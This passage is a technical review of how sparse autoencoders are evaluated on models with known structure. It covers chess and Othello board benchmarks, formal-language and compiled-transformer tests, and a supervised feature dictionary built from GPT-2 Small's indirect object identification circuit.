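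An SAE can therefore reconstruct boards very well without having a "knight on F3" latent. Like the merged "animal plus dog" latent, the narrow latents in the example represent combinations, which the reconstruction score doesn't penalize. Coverage is the better score for someone who wants one latent per property. Neither score uses the decoder directions, so a latent that fires at the right times but writes a blurred direction would not score lower on either.

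### Scores for SAEs, probes and a random model

Karvonen and colleagues compared the best SAE scores with those of linear probes. As a control, they trained SAEs on a copy of each model with random weights.

| | SAE on the random model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
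| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly pick up something that the models learned in training, since those on the random models can hardly reconstruct a board at all. They also miss information that is linearly available, because the probes do better throughout. The probes have labels, so a small gap would be no surprise. But the gap in coverage is large, and the researchers explain the difference between coverage and reconstruction as in the example above: many latents are precise detectors for a configuration of several squares. (Their appendix lists lower chess scores, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, and does not explain the difference.)

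The Othello coverage may look worse than it is. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reused the benchmark's code and noticed that it averages over 192 properties, including 64 for empty squares that it never scores, so even a perfect SAE could reach only 128/192, or 0.67. They left their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with the 2024 scores, which suggests that the 2024 scores have the same ceiling. If so, the 0.52 corresponds to about 0.78 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

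Because chess pieces start on known squares, an SAE could appear to reconstruct an early position using only how far the game has progressed. Karvonen and colleagues therefore did not score pieces on their starting squares. An SAE on the first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction when these pieces were included and 0.01 when they were excluded.

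They made no such correction for the strategic properties, and the random model shows where one would have been needed:

| The player to move ... | Linear probe F1, trained model | SAE coverage, trained model | SAE coverage, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| may still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| could give check next move | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
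| is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The coverage of 0.96 for the queen is only slightly higher than the 0.93 for an SAE on a random network, which probably scores well because queens tend to leave the board as the game goes on. The 0.54 for "could give check" is also unimpressive, because a latent that is always on would get an F1 of 0.52 if the property held in 35% of positions. For forks, even the probe reaches only 0.68. The model may not represent forks linearly, in which case missing them would not be a fault in the SAE.

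The perfect score for "is in check" doesn't show that the SAE found a feature of the board. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign after the move, and a trained model only has to retain that sign for a few characters. The score appears to be the benchmark's best result, and the random model does not reproduce it. But a random-weight control only detects information that any network would pass along, so it can't rule out shortcuts that a network has to learn.

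### What the benchmark found about training methods

The 2024 study also introduced a training method called p-annealing. It replaces the L1 penalty with the sum of $z_i^p$ over all latents, where $p$ starts at 1, which gives the ordinary L1 penalty, and gradually falls to 0.2. At a low $p$, the penalty is hardly larger for a strong activation than for a weak one. It therefore nearly counts the active latents, and the pressure to shrink their activations mostly disappears. Training starts at $p = 1$ because runs that used a low $p$ from the beginning tended to get stuck in poor solutions.

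SAEs with p-annealing had better coverage than those with a constant L1 penalty and did about as well as Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation per forward pass. SAEs with 8,192 latents had higher coverage and reconstruction than SAEs with 4,096, although they looked no better on the usual metrics, loss recovered and L0.

The method does not discourage merged latents. In the animal and dog example, merging lowers the penalty for a dog from 2 to 1.41 under L1 and from 2 to 1.07 with $p = 0.2$, so the incentive to merge is stronger with $p = 0.2$. Merging may partly explain why coverage stayed far below the probes' level for every training method, although Karvonen and colleagues did not test this.

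### Later uses of the benchmark

Bussmann and colleagues ran their Matryoshka SAEs on the chess model and found no clear difference from four other designs on either metric. Above an L0 of about 150, the Matryoshka SAEs did somewhat worse, which the researchers attributed to the model's small residual stream. They then concentrated on Gemma-2-2B. On *SynthSAEBench*, however, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best. The design may have little advantage on board squares because "knight on F3" is not a special case of "pawn on E4", or the reverse, in the way that "dog" is a special case of "animal".

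Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on the Othello model at similar sparsity, with L0 between 184 and 260. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so SAEs with the same width and about the same L0 can differ greatly in how much of the board one can read from them. Design may not explain all of this spread, because five of the SAEs came from the 2024 release and the other three were newly trained on rescaled activations.

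They also tested the SAEs on a practical task, detecting illegal moves without labels. Their detector measures how much the activations change from one turn to the next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time using the raw activations, and about 75% of the time using the latents of a Gated SAE. A supervised probe did so 94% of the time.

In an older report cited by Cao and colleagues, Huben and others used SAEs on the Othello model and found only 9 of 180 board features. This need not contradict a reconstruction score of 0.95, because a feature presumably counts as found only if a single latent represents it well, whereas reconstruction can combine many narrow latents.

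### Latents that track a variable without controlling it

A probe or a latent can track a property that the model never uses. There is good evidence that the model uses its representation of the board in Othello, since several studies that Cao and colleagues cite changed the model's next move by editing that representation. But coverage and reconstruction test only whether a latent fires at the right times, and a latent could do so without affecting any move.

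*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) tests SAEs on two-layer transformers trained on three artificial languages with hand-written grammars: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and simple English-like sentences. To write valid arithmetic expressions, a model has to track how many more expressions are needed to complete the formula. One SAE latent fires exactly when one more is needed. For the English-like language, the paper reports latents for each part of speech.

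They then passed the SAE's reconstruction on to the second layer and held the counter latent at its maximum, at zero or at minus its maximum. If the model relied on this latent, these changes should have made it stop too early or too late. Four formulas needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many under every setting. Holding the adjective latent at various values had almost no effect on the parts of speech in the output or on whether the sentences were grammatical.

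Menon and colleagues conclude that these latents only correlate with the variables, but there are other explanations for the counter. The reconstruction replaced the whole output of the first layer, so everything the second layer needed still passed through the SAE. Other latents may also have carried the count, in which case the SAE has split one variable over several latents and changing one isn't enough. Or the second layer may have recomputed the count from the tokens, which would make the first layer's counter real but redundant. The experiment can't separate these cases because the researchers knew the grammar of the language but not the algorithm the model had learned.

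The results also depended heavily on the type of SAE and on normalisation. With TopK SAEs and no normalisation, the model still wrote valid arithmetic from the reconstructions 99.9% of the time. Normalising both the inputs and the reconstructions reduced validity to zero. L1 SAEs did badly almost everywhere, so a failed edit on one SAE is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

Another small test used transformers trained on sequences from a random process with four hidden states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) grouped the activations into four clusters and checked whether they moved between clusters as the process moved between its states. Using an SAE did not improve the match, but this is weak evidence against SAEs, since this SAE had only 128 latents and trained for just two passes through the data. The control was more informative because it showed that an untrained transformer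 did almost as well as a trained one, with an error of 0.120 against 0.114, when the visible symbols made the hidden state easy to infer.

### Compiled programs

Researchers can know a model's algorithm for certain if they write it themselves. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program, written in a language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer. RASP has two basic operations, which match the two parts of a transformer layer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does, and a select-aggregate operation gathers values from other positions, as an attention head does.

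For example, a program can compute, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An elementwise operation marks each token 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise. A select-aggregate operation then attends equally to all positions so far and averages their marks. The compiler first builds a graph of these steps and determines which values each variable can take. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how it then translates each step into a transformer block that reads from and writes to subspaces of the residual stream. In the finished model, the researcher knows where each variable is and how changing its value affects the output.

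Compiled models differ a lot from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. An SAE would therefore have no overlapping directions to separate. The test could still be worth running, because Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE can merge even features at right angles if one fires only when the other does. Testing an SAE on a compiled program with two such variables would show whether this also happens inside a working transformer.

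InterpBench is a set of 86 transformers that follow a known circuit but have more natural weights. Of these, 85 implement RASP programs, and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues assign each variable of the program to a component of a new network, such as an attention head, and then train the network with three losses:

- The network must give the right answer on ordinary inputs.
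- When the researchers replace a component's activation with the one from a second input, the network's output must change in the same way as the program's does when its variable takes the value from the second input.
- When they replace the activation of a component that has no variable assigned to it, the output must stay the same.

The last loss distinguishes their method from earlier versions. Without it, a network can pass the swap test and still do part of the computation in components outside the circuit.

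### Few SAE tests on compiled models

Gupta and colleagues suggest that their models would be a good test for SAEs, which should recover the values of the program's variables. They did not run the test because each model performs only one task and so has too few features to show superposition.

Few other researchers seem to have tried this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) trained SAEs on four Tracr models, including one that reverses a list and one that sorts it, to find which parts of the attention heads belong to the circuit. For each part, they noted which latent was strongest on each example and counted the latents that came up only when the circuit was working. These counts separated circuit from non-circuit parts perfectly on all four programs.

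The perfect score means very little. A compiled model cannot switch its circuit off, so O'Neill and Bui created the examples of an inactive circuit by hand, setting the vectors of the parts in the circuit to zero and adding random noise to the others. In the normal examples, the circuit parts vary and the unused parts are always zero, so almost any method that counts distinct activations would tell the two kinds of example apart. They acknowledge that the task is relatively simple for this reason. The score also doesn't show whether any latent matched a variable of the program.

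A better test on an InterpBench model would be to find latents that track a variable and set only those latents to the values they have on a second input. The program determines what the output should then be. If the model doesn't produce that output, the researcher can largely rule out a backup copy of the variable in another component, because training has made the unassigned components irrelevant to the answer. Menon and colleagues had no such guarantee for their counter. InterpBench does not specify which direction in a component's activation stands for a variable, so latents would be judged by when they fire and how changing them affects the output.

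The shortage of features is harder to solve. One could train a single network to run dozens of programs, or use Lindner and colleagues' compressed Tracr models, which project the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Compression would make variables share dimensions, although Gupta and colleagues object that it leaves the model's structure as unnatural as before.

### Sparse transformers

Two newer kinds of model are closer to language models and still have parts that researchers can identify. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer in which the output of each MLP block is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. An SAE assumes this same form, so its decoder directions should match these vectors.

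The study compared an SAE with a transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower. Its latents were also closer to the true vectors, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than the SAE's. This is a nearest-latent score with the same weakness as MMCS, but the result makes sense because the input determines which neurons fire. The transcoder receives that input, while the SAE has to infer which neurons fired from a sum in which their vectors are already mixed. The SAE's shortfall here might therefore be due more to where it is applied than to sparse dictionaries in general.

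*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies trained models in which most weights are zero. Their circuits for simple tasks are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well, and removing the few components in a circuit severely damages performance on its task. The paper also describes linear maps, called bridges, trained to translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. With a bridge, a researcher could test an SAE on a fairly natural model by training the SAE on the ordinary model, translating the sparse model's circuit components into the ordinary model's activation space, and looking for matching latents. Either the bridge or the SAE could cause a mismatch, so the researcher would first have to show that editing a translated component changes the ordinary model's answer in the expected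 way.

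## Building a reference dictionary from the indirect object identification circuit

A reverse-engineered circuit can indicate what GPT-2 Small must represent for a few narrow tasks, even though the model was not built from a known program and ordinary English has no rulebook that lists this in advance. Makelov and colleagues used labels to build a dictionary of features for the best-studied of these tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), as a reference for judging SAEs. They worry that the facts and board positions used in other tests make sense to people but may not match what the model computes. Starting from a circuit reduces that risk because the experiments behind it show which information changes the model's answer.

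### The task and the logit difference

An IOI prompt names two people and then repeats one of them. The repeated name is the subject, and the other is the indirect object, which is the correct answer. The first two names can come in either order. "Mary and John ... John" is an ABB prompt, with the indirect object first, and "John and Mary ... John" is a BAB prompt.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2 Small's errors on the indirect object identification task, gives several reasons for using the task. The answer is a single token, so responses are easy to score. Researchers can vary the names, places, objects and wording separately, and they can compare new findings with earlier ones about the circuit.

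The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject, which also equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(IO) - \text{logit}(S) = \ln \frac{P(IO)}{P(S)}$$

On the prompts that Makelov and colleagues used, the average logit difference is about 3.3, which makes the correct name about 27 times as likely as the wrong one. The correct name has a higher logit than the wrong one on about 99% of these prompts, but the model's accuracy is only about 91% because a third token sometimes has a higher logit than both names. The logit difference is also more sensitive than accuracy. If removing one attention head lowers it from 3.3 to 3.0 on every prompt, the head contributes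 something even if no answer changes.

### How the circuit finds the name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, and attends more to tokens whose keys match the query more closely. Its output is the sum of the values, weighted by attention.

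On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the circuit works roughly as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads send a similar signal by a longer route. They attend to the token after the first "John", where previous-token heads have left a copy of information about the name.
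2. At the final "to", four S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on to the queries of the name movers.
3. Three name movers, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to. The signal turns their attention away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

Two negative name movers lower the logit of the correct answer, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Eight backup name movers take over if the main ones fail. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

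To find out what the S-Inhibition heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered prompts. Some alterations changed which name the signal pointed to, some swapped the positions of the two names, and some did both. The table gives the average logit difference after each replacement.

| Name in the signal | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 3.55 | −0.99 |
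| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The indirect object | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The heads therefore carry both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and the two effects are roughly additive. Position has the larger effect, since swapping it is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average, while changing the name is not.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction of the circuit. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John, the name already repeated, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length does not explain the errors. When they kept only the circuit and replaced everything else in the attention layers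 with average activations, 87% of the logit difference remained. These results are good evidence for the main outline of the circuit, although their harder tests found gaps in it.

### One feature for each value of an attribute

An attribute is a labelled property of a prompt. Makelov and colleagues chose three that match the information in the circuit:

- **IO**, the name of the indirect object, which the name movers copy.
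- **S**, the name of the subject, which the S-Inhibition heads signal.
- **Pos**, the order of the names, either ABB or BAB, which stands in for the position signal.

The binary Pos attribute is enough because each sentence template has only two places where the subject can first appear. It doesn't distinguish between the model tracking the absolute position, the distance between the two occurrences, or the order of the names. Wang and colleagues suspected that distance was the main factor, because taking the signal from prompts with longer openings made no difference.

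The dataset had 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places in three sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues ran 20,000 prompts through the model and recorded the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads at the relevant tokens. For each of these locations, they computed a separate dictionary. The feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts:

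$$u_{IO=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid IO = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The features for S and Pos follow the same formula. To rebuild the activation for a prompt, one adds the three features that apply to it to the overall mean:

$$\hat{a} = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{IO} + u_S + u_{Pos}$$

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, with the overall mean in place of the decoder's offset and exactly three active latents. But each feature always has the same strength, while an SAE's latents can vary in strength. Makelov and colleagues consider a fixed strength reasonable here because a name is either in the sentence or not. It would be a poor assumption for a property with degrees, such as how positive a review is.

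A small example shows the method. Suppose a location has only two dimensions and carries only the indirect object and the order, so that all S features are zero. The subject is always some third person, and the four kinds of prompt are equally common:

| Indirect object | ABB | BAB |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| John | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The overall mean is (2, 0). The average for Mary is (3, 0), so the feature for Mary is (1, 0), and the feature for John is (−1, 0). Similarly, the features for ABB and BAB are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rebuilding Mary/ABB gives (2, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1), which matches the actual activation exactly.

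The dictionary also lets us edit activations. Subtracting Mary's feature and adding John's changes Mary to John without changing the order: (3, 1) − (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (1, 1), which is the true activation for John/ABB.

The example works because changing the name moves the activation by the same amount in both orders. If the activation for John/BAB were (1, −3) instead, the same edit would give (1, 0) rather than (1, 1). Labels therefore produce a good dictionary only if the model combines the attributes roughly by addition, which has to be tested empirically.

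At a real location in the model, the dictionary has 434 features in a 64-dimensional space, with one feature for each of 216 names in each of two roles and one for each of two orders. If this dictionary works, the model must represent the names with overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis suggests.

### When the attributes are correlated

Adding an attribute to a dictionary of mean features doesn't change the features already in it. If a linear probe could not detect an attribute at a location, the features for that attribute shrink to zero as the data grows. Researchers can therefore include all three attributes at every location without first deciding which ones belong there. With 20,000 prompts, however, each name is the indirect object in only about 93, so a feature that should be zero would still be about a tenth as long as the typical distance between an activation and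 the mean.

The method fails when attributes are correlated, because each feature then includes part of the others. Suppose the four activations are the same, but Mary appears in four ABB prompts and one BAB prompt, and John in one ABB prompt and four BAB prompts. The overall mean is still (2, 0), but Mary's average is now (3, 0.6), so her feature is (1, 0.6). The feature for ABB is (0.6, 1). The reconstruction of Mary/ABB is then (3.6, 1.6) instead of (3, 1). Changing Mary to John in the original activation gives (1, −0.2) instead of (1, 1), so the edit also moves the order more than halfway from ABB to BAB.

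For such data, Makelov and colleagues recommend a least-squares dictionary, which chooses all the features together to minimise the reconstruction error:

$$\min_{u} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p} \left\| a(p) - \mathbb{E}[a] - u_{IO(p)} - u_{S(p)} - u_{Pos(p)} \right\|_2^2$$

Each feature is still an average over the prompts with a given value, but the other features are subtracted before averaging. In the unbalanced example, this recovers the original features (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly. The objective is close to an SAE's, but it needs no sparsity penalty because the labels fix which features are active.

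The IOI prompts combine names and orders at random, so Makelov and colleagues could use the simpler mean features. (The two names in a prompt must differ, which creates a slight correlation, but with 216 names it hardly matters.) Real text is rarely this balanced, so building a reference dictionary from it will probably require least squares.

### Where to test the dictionary

Editing a single head often has little effect, because other heads carry the same information or take over its role. Makelov and colleagues therefore edited whole cross-sections, which are groups of heads that share a role in the circuit. The circuit suggests what effect an edit to each cross-section should have.

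| Cross-section | Main information | Expected effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads | S and Pos | Changing S or Pos disrupts the signal, changing IO does nothing |
| Values of S-Inhibition heads | S and Pos | The same |
| Outputs of S-Inhibition heads | S and Pos | The same |
| Queries of name movers and backups | S and Pos | Changing Pos draws attention to the wrong name |
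| Queries and keys of name movers and backups together | S and Pos in the queries, names and positions in the keys | Changing S or Pos on both sides does little, because they still match |
| Outputs of name movers and backups | IO | Changing IO changes the answer, changing S or Pos does little |

In the fifth row, the heads compare queries with keys, so changing both consistently preserves the comparison. It is unclear from the circuit what effect changing the indirect object there should have.

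### Checking the reference before scoring any SAE

A poor reference dictionary could make a good SAE look bad, so Makelov and colleagues first tested the dictionary on 5,000 new prompts. The dictionary has no features for names missing from the data used to build it, so the new prompts had to reuse names from that data. They could differ only in how they combined the names and in their other words.

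The first pair of tests covers reconstruction. Sufficiency measures how much of the logit difference remains when the reconstructions replace the activations in a whole cross-section:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{average logit difference with } \hat{a}}{\text{average logit difference with } a}$$

Necessity tests the opposite, whether anything useful is left once the reconstruction is gone. The experimenter keeps only the overall mean and the reconstruction error, $\mathbb{E}[a] + (a - \hat{a})$. If the error contains nothing relevant to the task, the model should do as badly as under mean ablation:

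$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|LD_{mean} - LD_{error}|}{|LD_{mean} - LD_{clean}|}$$

Here $LD$ is the average logit difference. Suppose it is 3.3 normally, 0.3 under mean ablation, and 0.6 when mean ablation leaves the reconstruction error in place. The necessity score is then 1 − (0.6 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.9. Mean ablation is a stricter baseline than zero ablation because it removes only what varies between prompts and keeps what they all share, such as their grammar.

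The supervised dictionary did well on both tests. Like loss recovered, though, these tests judge only the sum of the features.

Editing tests the features separately. For each edit, the experimenter runs a counterfactual prompt that differs from the original only in the edited attribute, and patches its activations into the original run. Edit accuracy is the share of edits after which the model predicts the same next token as it does with the patched activations. Makelov and colleagues found edit accuracy above 80% for the supervised edits of IO and Pos in every cross-section they tested.

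Edits of the subject were much less informative, because the model often gave the same answer as the true counterfactual even without an edit. The experiment by Wang and colleagues may explain why. When the S-Inhibition heads signalled an unrelated name, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45, so the model usually still gave the correct answer. A dictionary with useless S features could therefore get a high edit accuracy. Each edit accuracy should appear alongside the accuracy without an edit. For the subject, comparing logit differences would probably be more revealing than comparing predicted tokens.

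The third check used linear probes that predict IO, S and Pos from the activations at a single location. After an edit to the indirect object, for example, the IO probe should predict the new name, and the S and Pos probes should still predict the original subject and order. The probes mostly did so with high accuracy. This check provides weaker evidence than edit accuracy because probes and mean features both depend on how the average activation differs between labels, but it tests for side effects that may not change the predicted next token.

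### Other ways to describe a prompt

The choice of attributes matters as much as the method for computing the features. Makelov and colleagues found that an alternative dictionary, which labels each prompt with its first, second and third name, approximates the model badly, even though these names determine the subject, the indirect object and their order.

The likely reason is that the dictionary adds one vector per name, and no such sum can represent whether the third name matches the first or the second. The vector for a third name of "John", for example, is the same whether John came first or second. Mean features would also mix the two cases, because a first name of "Mary" is the indirect object in only half of the prompts, and so is a second name of "John". For "Mary, John, John", the dictionary would rebuild a name mover's output as half Mary and half John, which would give the model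 no basis for choosing between them.

Makelov and colleagues also tried a coupled description with two attributes, one combining IO with Pos and the other combining S with Pos. It is more flexible because the name Mary can have one feature when it comes first and an unrelated one when it comes second. Both attributes include Pos, so they are correlated, and the comparison used least-squares features.

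The extra flexibility made little difference. Reconstructions from the two descriptions agreed closely, with an explained variance between 0.91 and 1 when averaged over each class of heads and type of activation. Each coupled feature also tended to be close to the name's independent feature plus half of the order feature. In the small example, the coupled feature for Mary/ABB would be (1, 0) + ½(0, 1) = (1, 0.5), and the subject's feature would contain the other half of the order feature. To check this, the researchers compared the difference between a name's two coupled features with the difference between the ABB and BAB features. The cosine similarities were clearly higher than chance, which is about 1/8 in 64 dimensions.

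This result favours the simpler description, because the model does not seem to use a separate representation of each name for each order. It doesn't show that the three attributes are the only good choice. Adding features for the gender commonly associated with each name brought no benefit in these tests, but a dictionary with such features might describe the model equally well.

### Which features interact, and what this revealed about head L10H0

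The supervised features automatically have an F1 of 1, because the labels determine when they are active. Makelov and colleagues therefore examined how features in one part of the circuit interact with those in another, which the labels do not determine in advance.

The attention score, which determines how much attention a head pays to a token, is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their dimension. If each is a mean plus three features, the score splits into 16 terms:

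$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{64}} \approx \frac{1}{8} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} u^{query}_i \cdot u^{key}_j, \qquad i, j \in \{\text{mean}, IO, S, Pos\}$$

If the circuit's description is right, only a few of these terms should matter. For example, the S feature in a name mover's query should interact with the S feature in the key at the first "John", but not with the order.

In the name mover head L10H0 (layer 10, head 0), most of the 16 interaction terms were close to zero. Two of the exceptions fit the known circuit, with S features interacting with S features at the first "John" and Pos features interacting with Pos features at both names. Other ways of computing the dictionary gave less sparse patterns. The averaging does not force query and key features to pair up this way, so the sparsity is good evidence that the dictionary reflects how the head works.

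The third exception, which was new, was a negative interaction in L10H0 between the IO feature in the query and the IO feature in the key at "Mary". L10H0 therefore reduces its attention to both names, including the correct one, and effectively relies on their order to choose between them. The other two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, showed no such interaction.

To find where this information came from, Makelov and colleagues split the outputs of earlier heads into features and measured how much each contributed to L10H0's query. The S and Pos features came from the S-Inhibition heads, as expected, while the IO features came from the two name movers in layer 9. These name movers write "Mary" at the final token before L10H0 runs, so L10H0's query includes it. The effect is moderate. Removing either the IO or the S information from L10H0's queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5.

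The connection between the layers also affects how to edit the model. If a researcher changes "Mary" to "Alice" in the outputs of layer 9, the change already reaches L10H0's query, and repeating the edit in layer 10 may push the activations to values they would never normally take. Makelov and colleagues ran into this problem with the name movers in layers 9 and 10, so they computed every edit in a cross-section from the unedited run and patched them all in at once.

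## Scoring an SAE on the indirect object identification circuit

After the supervised dictionary passed its checks, Makelov and colleagues used it to score SAEs trained on the same attention heads. They compared task SAEs, which learned only from IOI prompts, with full-distribution SAEs, which learned from a large collection of web text and so also had to represent everything else the heads do.

An SAE's latents have no labels, and they may divide up the names differently from the supervised dictionary. For example, one latent might fire for "Mary or John" and another for "Mary or Alice". Neither matches the supervised feature for Mary, but when both fire, the name must be Mary, and someone could still edit the name by changing a few latents. Makelov and colleagues suspect that their SAEs learned something closer to this than to one latent per name, so they designed tests that don't require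 latents to match supervised features one to one. The tests measure how well the reconstructions support the task, whether changing a few latents can change one attribute, and whether the latents have simple descriptions in terms of names and positions.

### Sufficiency and necessity of the reconstructions

Measuring sufficiency and necessity doesn't require labels for the latents, so both measures apply to an SAE exactly as they do to the supervised dictionary. If the average logit difference falls from 3.3 to 3.0 when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations in a cross-section, sufficiency is 3.0/3.3, or about 0.91.

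A sufficiency of 0.91 is less impressive if the model still performs well without the cross-section. Suppose mean ablation of the same heads leaves a logit difference of 2.4. An SAE that output the average activation for every prompt would score 2.4/3.3, or 0.73, without carrying any information about the names. The real SAE would have recovered (3.0 − 2.4)/(3.3 − 2.4), or two thirds, of what the heads contribute. Makelov and colleagues used this stricter scale to choose SAEs for individual heads. Their necessity score already includes mean ablation.

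In the ICLR 2025 version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues judged the L1/ReLU task SAEs to be good on both measures and the full-distribution SAEs to be poor. They had rated the task SAEs less favorably in the May 2024 preprint, describing the SAEs' approximation as significantly worse than the supervised dictionary's, though not catastrophically bad.

The paper attributes the gap between the two kinds of SAE to the training data, since IOI prompts are a tiny part of ordinary text. The full-distribution SAEs may also have been weak in general. Depending on the location, 20% to 90% of their latents fired less than once in a million activations. Most of the SAEs recovered between 0.4 and 0.9 of the loss on web text, measured against mean ablation, so those at the low end poorly reconstructed even the kind of text they were trained on.

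### Changing one attribute with a few latents

The editing test starts with two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "Mary" in the original and "Mike" in the counterfactual. The SAE encodes the activations from both. An edit can remove latents that are active on the original prompt and add latents that are active on the counterfactual one, with the strengths they have there. It can make at most $k$ such changes, and it should bring the original activation $a_s$ as close as possible to the counterfactual activation $a_t$:

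$$\min_{R,\,A} \; \left\| a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i u_i - a_t \right\|_2^2, \qquad |R| + |A| \le k$$

$R$ and $A$ are the sets of removed and added latents, $u_i$ is a latent's decoder direction, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are its strengths on the two prompts. Finding the best sets exactly can take too long to be practical, so Makelov and colleagues used a greedy search, which builds up the edit one change at a time. They called this method interpretation-agnostic because it doesn't use the latents' meanings and can select different latents for every prompt.

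The interpretation-aware method is more constrained. It removes the $k/2$ latents active on the original prompt that have the highest F1 scores for "the indirect object is Mary". It then adds the $k/2$ latents active on the counterfactual prompt that have the highest F1 scores for "the indirect object is Mike". Both methods need the counterfactual activation, so their results are an upper limit on how well someone could edit a model without it.

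With $k = 2$, an edit can replace one latent with another, just as a supervised edit replaces one feature with another. Makelov and colleagues scored both kinds of edit by edit accuracy.

An SAE can get a perfect edit accuracy without separating the attributes at all. Take the earlier example of a location with two dimensions, where Mary/ABB has the activation (3, 1), John/ABB has (1, 1), and the overall mean is (2, 0). One SAE has separate latents for names and orders, while another has a latent for each combination of a name and an order. To change Mary to John in an ABB prompt, they make these edits:

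| | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the original prompt | "Mary" and "ABB" | "Mary and ABB" |
| Removed | "Mary", (1, 0) | "Mary and ABB", (1, 1) |
| Added | "John", (−1, 0) | "John and ABB", (−1, 1) |
| Activation after the edit | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Weight removed | 0.5 | 1 |

Both edits use one swap and produce exactly the right activation, so a probe for side effects would also detect no problem. But the edit in the second SAE overwrites everything that SAE encodes about the prompt and writes the order back in along with the new name. The second SAE has no latent for "Mary" that someone could remove without first checking the order.

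The last row shows the difference. Makelov and colleagues defined the weight of an active latent as its contribution to the reconstruction $\hat{a}$, leaving out the decoder's offset $b_{dec}$:

$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{(\alpha_i u_i) \cdot (\hat{a} - b_{dec})}{\|\hat{a} - b_{dec}\|_2^2}$$

The weights of all active latents add up to 1. In the example, $\hat{a} - b_{dec}$ is (1, 1), so the "Mary" latent has a weight of (1, 0)·(1, 1)/2 = 0.5, and the combined latent has a weight of (1, 1)·(1, 1)/2 = 1. The magnitude of an edit is the total weight of the latents it removes. A latent that points against the rest of the reconstruction can have a negative weight, but the negative weights in the task SAEs averaged only −0.002.

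A large edit can be appropriate. If the indirect object's name makes up 90% of an activation, changing the name should remove about 90% of the weight. The supervised edit shows how much to remove for each attribute and location. If it removes 0.5 of the weight and the SAE's edit removes 0.8, the SAE's edit is 60% of the way from the supervised edit to overwriting the whole activation.

The size of the dictionary limits how much merging is possible. One latent for every combination of indirect object, subject and order would take about 93,000 latents, far more than any of these SAEs had. But one latent for every combination of a name and an order would take only 432, and the first task SAEs had 1,024. A high edit accuracy reported without a magnitude is therefore hard to interpret even for SAEs of modest size.

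### How the editing results changed between 2024 and 2025

The May 2024 preprint tested only L1/ReLU SAEs. With two, four or six changes, the task SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. They removed more weight than the supervised edits did, but not all of it. As with the supervised dictionary, edits of the subject were mostly uninformative, except in the queries of the name movers, where the SAEs failed. The full-distribution SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a measurable effect, and their edits sometimes removed nearly all the weight.

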